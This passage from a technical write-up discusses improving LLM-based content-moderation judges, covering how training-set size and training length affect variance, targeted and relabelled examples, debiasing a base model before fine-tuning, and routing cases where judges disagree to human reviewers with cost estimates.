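| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

The standard deviation fell from 0.016 with 500 examples to 0.005 with 5,000, but the whole drop came between 500 and 1,000. These estimates are rough because there were only four judges at each size. When the measured value is 0.005, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.019.

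The improvement may come more from longer training than from additional labels. The judges were trained for five passes through their data, so those with 5,000 examples had ten times as many training steps as those with 500. A judge trained instead for 50 passes through one set of 500 examples scored 0.828, which is most of the improvement from 0.746 to 0.840.

All 16 judges in the table have the same base model, so the smaller spread shows that the choice of examples mattered less but doesn't measure the base model's influence. The researchers also trained a judge from Gemma 3 4B. Training on WildGuardMix with reasoning raised Llama's F1 score from 0.774 to 0.841 and Gemma's from 0.715 to 0.830. This shrank the gap between them from 5.9 points to 1.1, but the two judges could still give opposite verdicts on many inputs.

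At 57 seconds each, 5,000 labels take one person about 79 hours. If the new labels don't help, the most likely reason is that they cover the same kinds of examples as the old ones. F1 rose until about 5,000 examples, and the full dataset gave no further gain.

Sreedhar and colleagues also tried giving difficult examples more weight. They ran a judge four times on each training example and trained again on those it got right two or three times, which raised F1 by about half a point. They left out examples the judge got wrong more often, because those may be mislabeled. But "right" only means matching the existing label, and on borderline prompts, Ferrao's annotators rejected over a quarter of those labels. Relabeling such examples before training on them again would be safer.

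### Labels aimed at weak points

When the problem is confined to one topic, such as medicine doses, a developer can add training examples on just that topic, but this can go wrong, as Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) show in *Checking HateCheck*. They took BERT classifiers already trained on tweets and fine-tuned them further on part of HateCheck, a hate speech test that covers 29 behaviors. In separate runs, they left out one behavior, one identity group, or a whole class of related behaviors, such as everything involving negation.

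Accuracy improved on held-out behaviors and identity groups, but not on held-out classes. Examples of one kind of negation may therefore help with another kind, while examples of threats or slurs probably won't. The extra training also significantly lowered macro F1 on ordinary tweets, in all four combinations of training and test data.

The classifiers had partly learned the quirks of the test. In HateCheck, every sentence with spaces between the letters is hateful. One tweet used that spacing to beg for a scholarship, and a classifier's probability for the correct label, "not hateful," fell from 98% to 1%. The developer should therefore add harmless examples in the same format as the harmful ones. Mixing the new examples with the original training data might also limit the damage, but Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on the two in sequence and did not test a mixture.

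Ferrao's relabelled prompts are also targeted examples, since the team chose them for their difficulty. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's F1 before and after the team fine-tuned it on these prompts and the annotators' descriptions of the users' intent.

| Test | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| XSTest | 0.902 | 0.884 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.820 | 0.811 |
| ToxicChat | 0.644 | 0.727 |
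| OpenAI moderation set | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.802 | 0.808 |

The average rose only because of the gain on ToxicChat, and three of the five scores fell. The team had used other ToxicChat data to choose which version of the judge to keep, which may have added to that gain.

### Correcting the base model before fine-tuning

A developer who builds many judges from one base model might prefer to correct that model once. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while penalizing a known bias. They then discarded its output layer and fine-tuned it on another dataset without the penalty.

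For hate speech, the bias was a tendency to flag harmless text that mentions groups such as Muslims. The researchers deleted each identity word from a training text, measured how much the score changed, and added the squared changes to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of (change in score after deleting the word)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, which teaches the model to rely less on the identity words.

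The table gives results for two hate speech datasets, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. False alarms are the share of harmless *New York Times* sentences about identity groups that the classifier flagged.

| Training | Gab F1 | Gab false alarms | Stormfront F1 | Stormfront false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 49.6 | 27.9% | 53.7 | 26.9% |
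| Other dataset first, no penalty | 47.8 | 33.3% | 55.8 | 23.0% |
| Other dataset first, with penalty | 49.9 | 24.7% | 56.4 | 18.8% |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 43.4 | 18.8% | 51.5 | 16.3% |

Part of the correction remained after the later fine-tuning, and F1 did not fall. Applying the penalty during the final training removed more false alarms but lowered F1 by two to six points. The false alarm rates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 11 points, so the Gab results in particular are uncertain. The clearest gain is on Stormfront, where the false alarm rate was 18.8% after early training with the penalty and 23.0% after early training without it, each with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

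The method was less reliable for other biases. When the researchers tried to correct three biases in one model, one version of the method produced unusable classifiers for one of the final tasks in five of six runs. Freezing the corrected weights did not reliably preserve the benefit. On Stormfront, freezing them raised false alarms to 35.4% and lowered F1 to 47.3.

The developer also has to know the bias in advance and describe it, in this case with a list of 25 identity terms. Unlisted biases remain, and the final labels can reintroduce the listed ones. Steed and colleagues advise developers to focus on the quality of the fine-tuning data instead. For a single judge, correcting the final training is usually better.

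### Sending disputed cases to people

Some disagreements will remain after any retraining. Eisenstein's team averaged reward models from several pretraining runs, but few developers have enough runs to do the same with judges. They can instead run two judges with different base models and send the cases on which the judges disagree to human reviewers.

Choosing cases for review by disagreement alone may select too many. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano read 1,000 texts from a hate speech dataset and decide whether to remove each one. Each copy had instructions to emphasize a different concern, such as free expression or protection from harm. Fewer than four of the five agreed on 762 texts, so sending all of those to reviewers would have left only 238 for the software to decide.

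The researchers therefore also measured how similar the copies' written reasons were. On 127 of the 762 texts, the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, and human annotators disagreed most about those texts. Combining this similarity with the split in votes gave an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the quarter of texts on which annotators disagreed most, compared with 0.66 for the split alone. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a text from that quarter above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

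Reviewing only the 127 texts would miss at least 123 of the 250 in the most contested quarter. The method also predicts where people disagree, not where the software is wrong. All five copies share a base model, so their disagreements come from their instructions. Wawer and Chudziak did not test judges with different base models or measure the cost of review.

### What escalation costs

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated costs for general-purpose models that decide whether content breaks a platform's rules. They set the cost of a human review at 0.64 times that of an error. On a test where GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in about 900 decisions, they reported a cost of $127 without review and $38 with their best rule, which sent 148 decisions to people.

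That comparison exaggerates the saving. Their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors and then also subtracts its cost. The published F1 scores imply that reviewers would catch 105 of the 150 errors and miss 45. Together, the 148 reviews and 45 missed errors cost as much as about 140 errors, which is about 7% less than the cost of 150 errors without review. A simpler rule based on the model's confidence sent 331 decisions to reviewers and caught 117 errors, which by the same method costs as much as 245 errors.

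Bachar and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right, which is unlikely on disputed cases. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the reviewed cases and reviewers are right on a share r, they correct e × r of the cases and introduce errors in (1 − e)(1 − r). The net reduction in errors per review is

e × r − (1 − e)(1 − r) = e + r − 1

If reviewers are right 90% of the time, having them review cases reduces errors only when the judge is wrong on more than 10% of those cases.

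Consider an invented service that uses a Llama-based judge, runs a Qwen-based one alongside it, and sends every disagreement to a person.

| Item | Per day |
|---|---|
| Replies | 50,000 |
| Errors by the Llama-based judge | 2,000 (4%) |
| Replies on which the two judges disagree | 1,500 (3%) |
| Llama-based judge's errors among those 1,500 | 660 (44%) |
| Reviewer time, at one minute per reply | 25 hours |
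| Reviewer cost, at $30 an hour | $750 |
| Errors corrected, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 594 |
| New errors that reviewers introduce | 84 |
| Net reduction in errors | 510 |

Removing an error costs about $1.47, so the reviews are worthwhile if an average error costs the service more than that. The second judge adds little to the cost. At the speed Sreedhar and colleagues measured for a judge that doesn't write out its reasoning, it would process 50,000 replies in about 16 minutes on eight graphics processors.

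The test with fresh labels can reduce the cost of review. Suppose 400 of each day's disputed replies are about medicine doses, and the test shows that the Llama-based judge is wrong on 70% of them. Using the Qwen-based judge's verdict for this topic would remove 160 errors a day without any review. Reviewing all 400 would remove 240, but removing the extra 80 would cost $200, or $2.50 each. The service could reasonably switch judges for medicine doses and keep its reviewers for topics where neither judge is clearly better.

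Both judges are wrong on another 1,340 replies a day. Reviewers can find these errors only by checking replies on which the judges agree, which is an expensive way to correct them. Of 1,500 replies chosen at random from the whole day's traffic, about 60 would be misclassified. Even if reviewers were right on 98% of these mostly easy replies, they would remove a net 30 errors, at $25 each. A small random sample is still worth reviewing each week, because it shows which errors the two judges share and therefore which labels to collect next.
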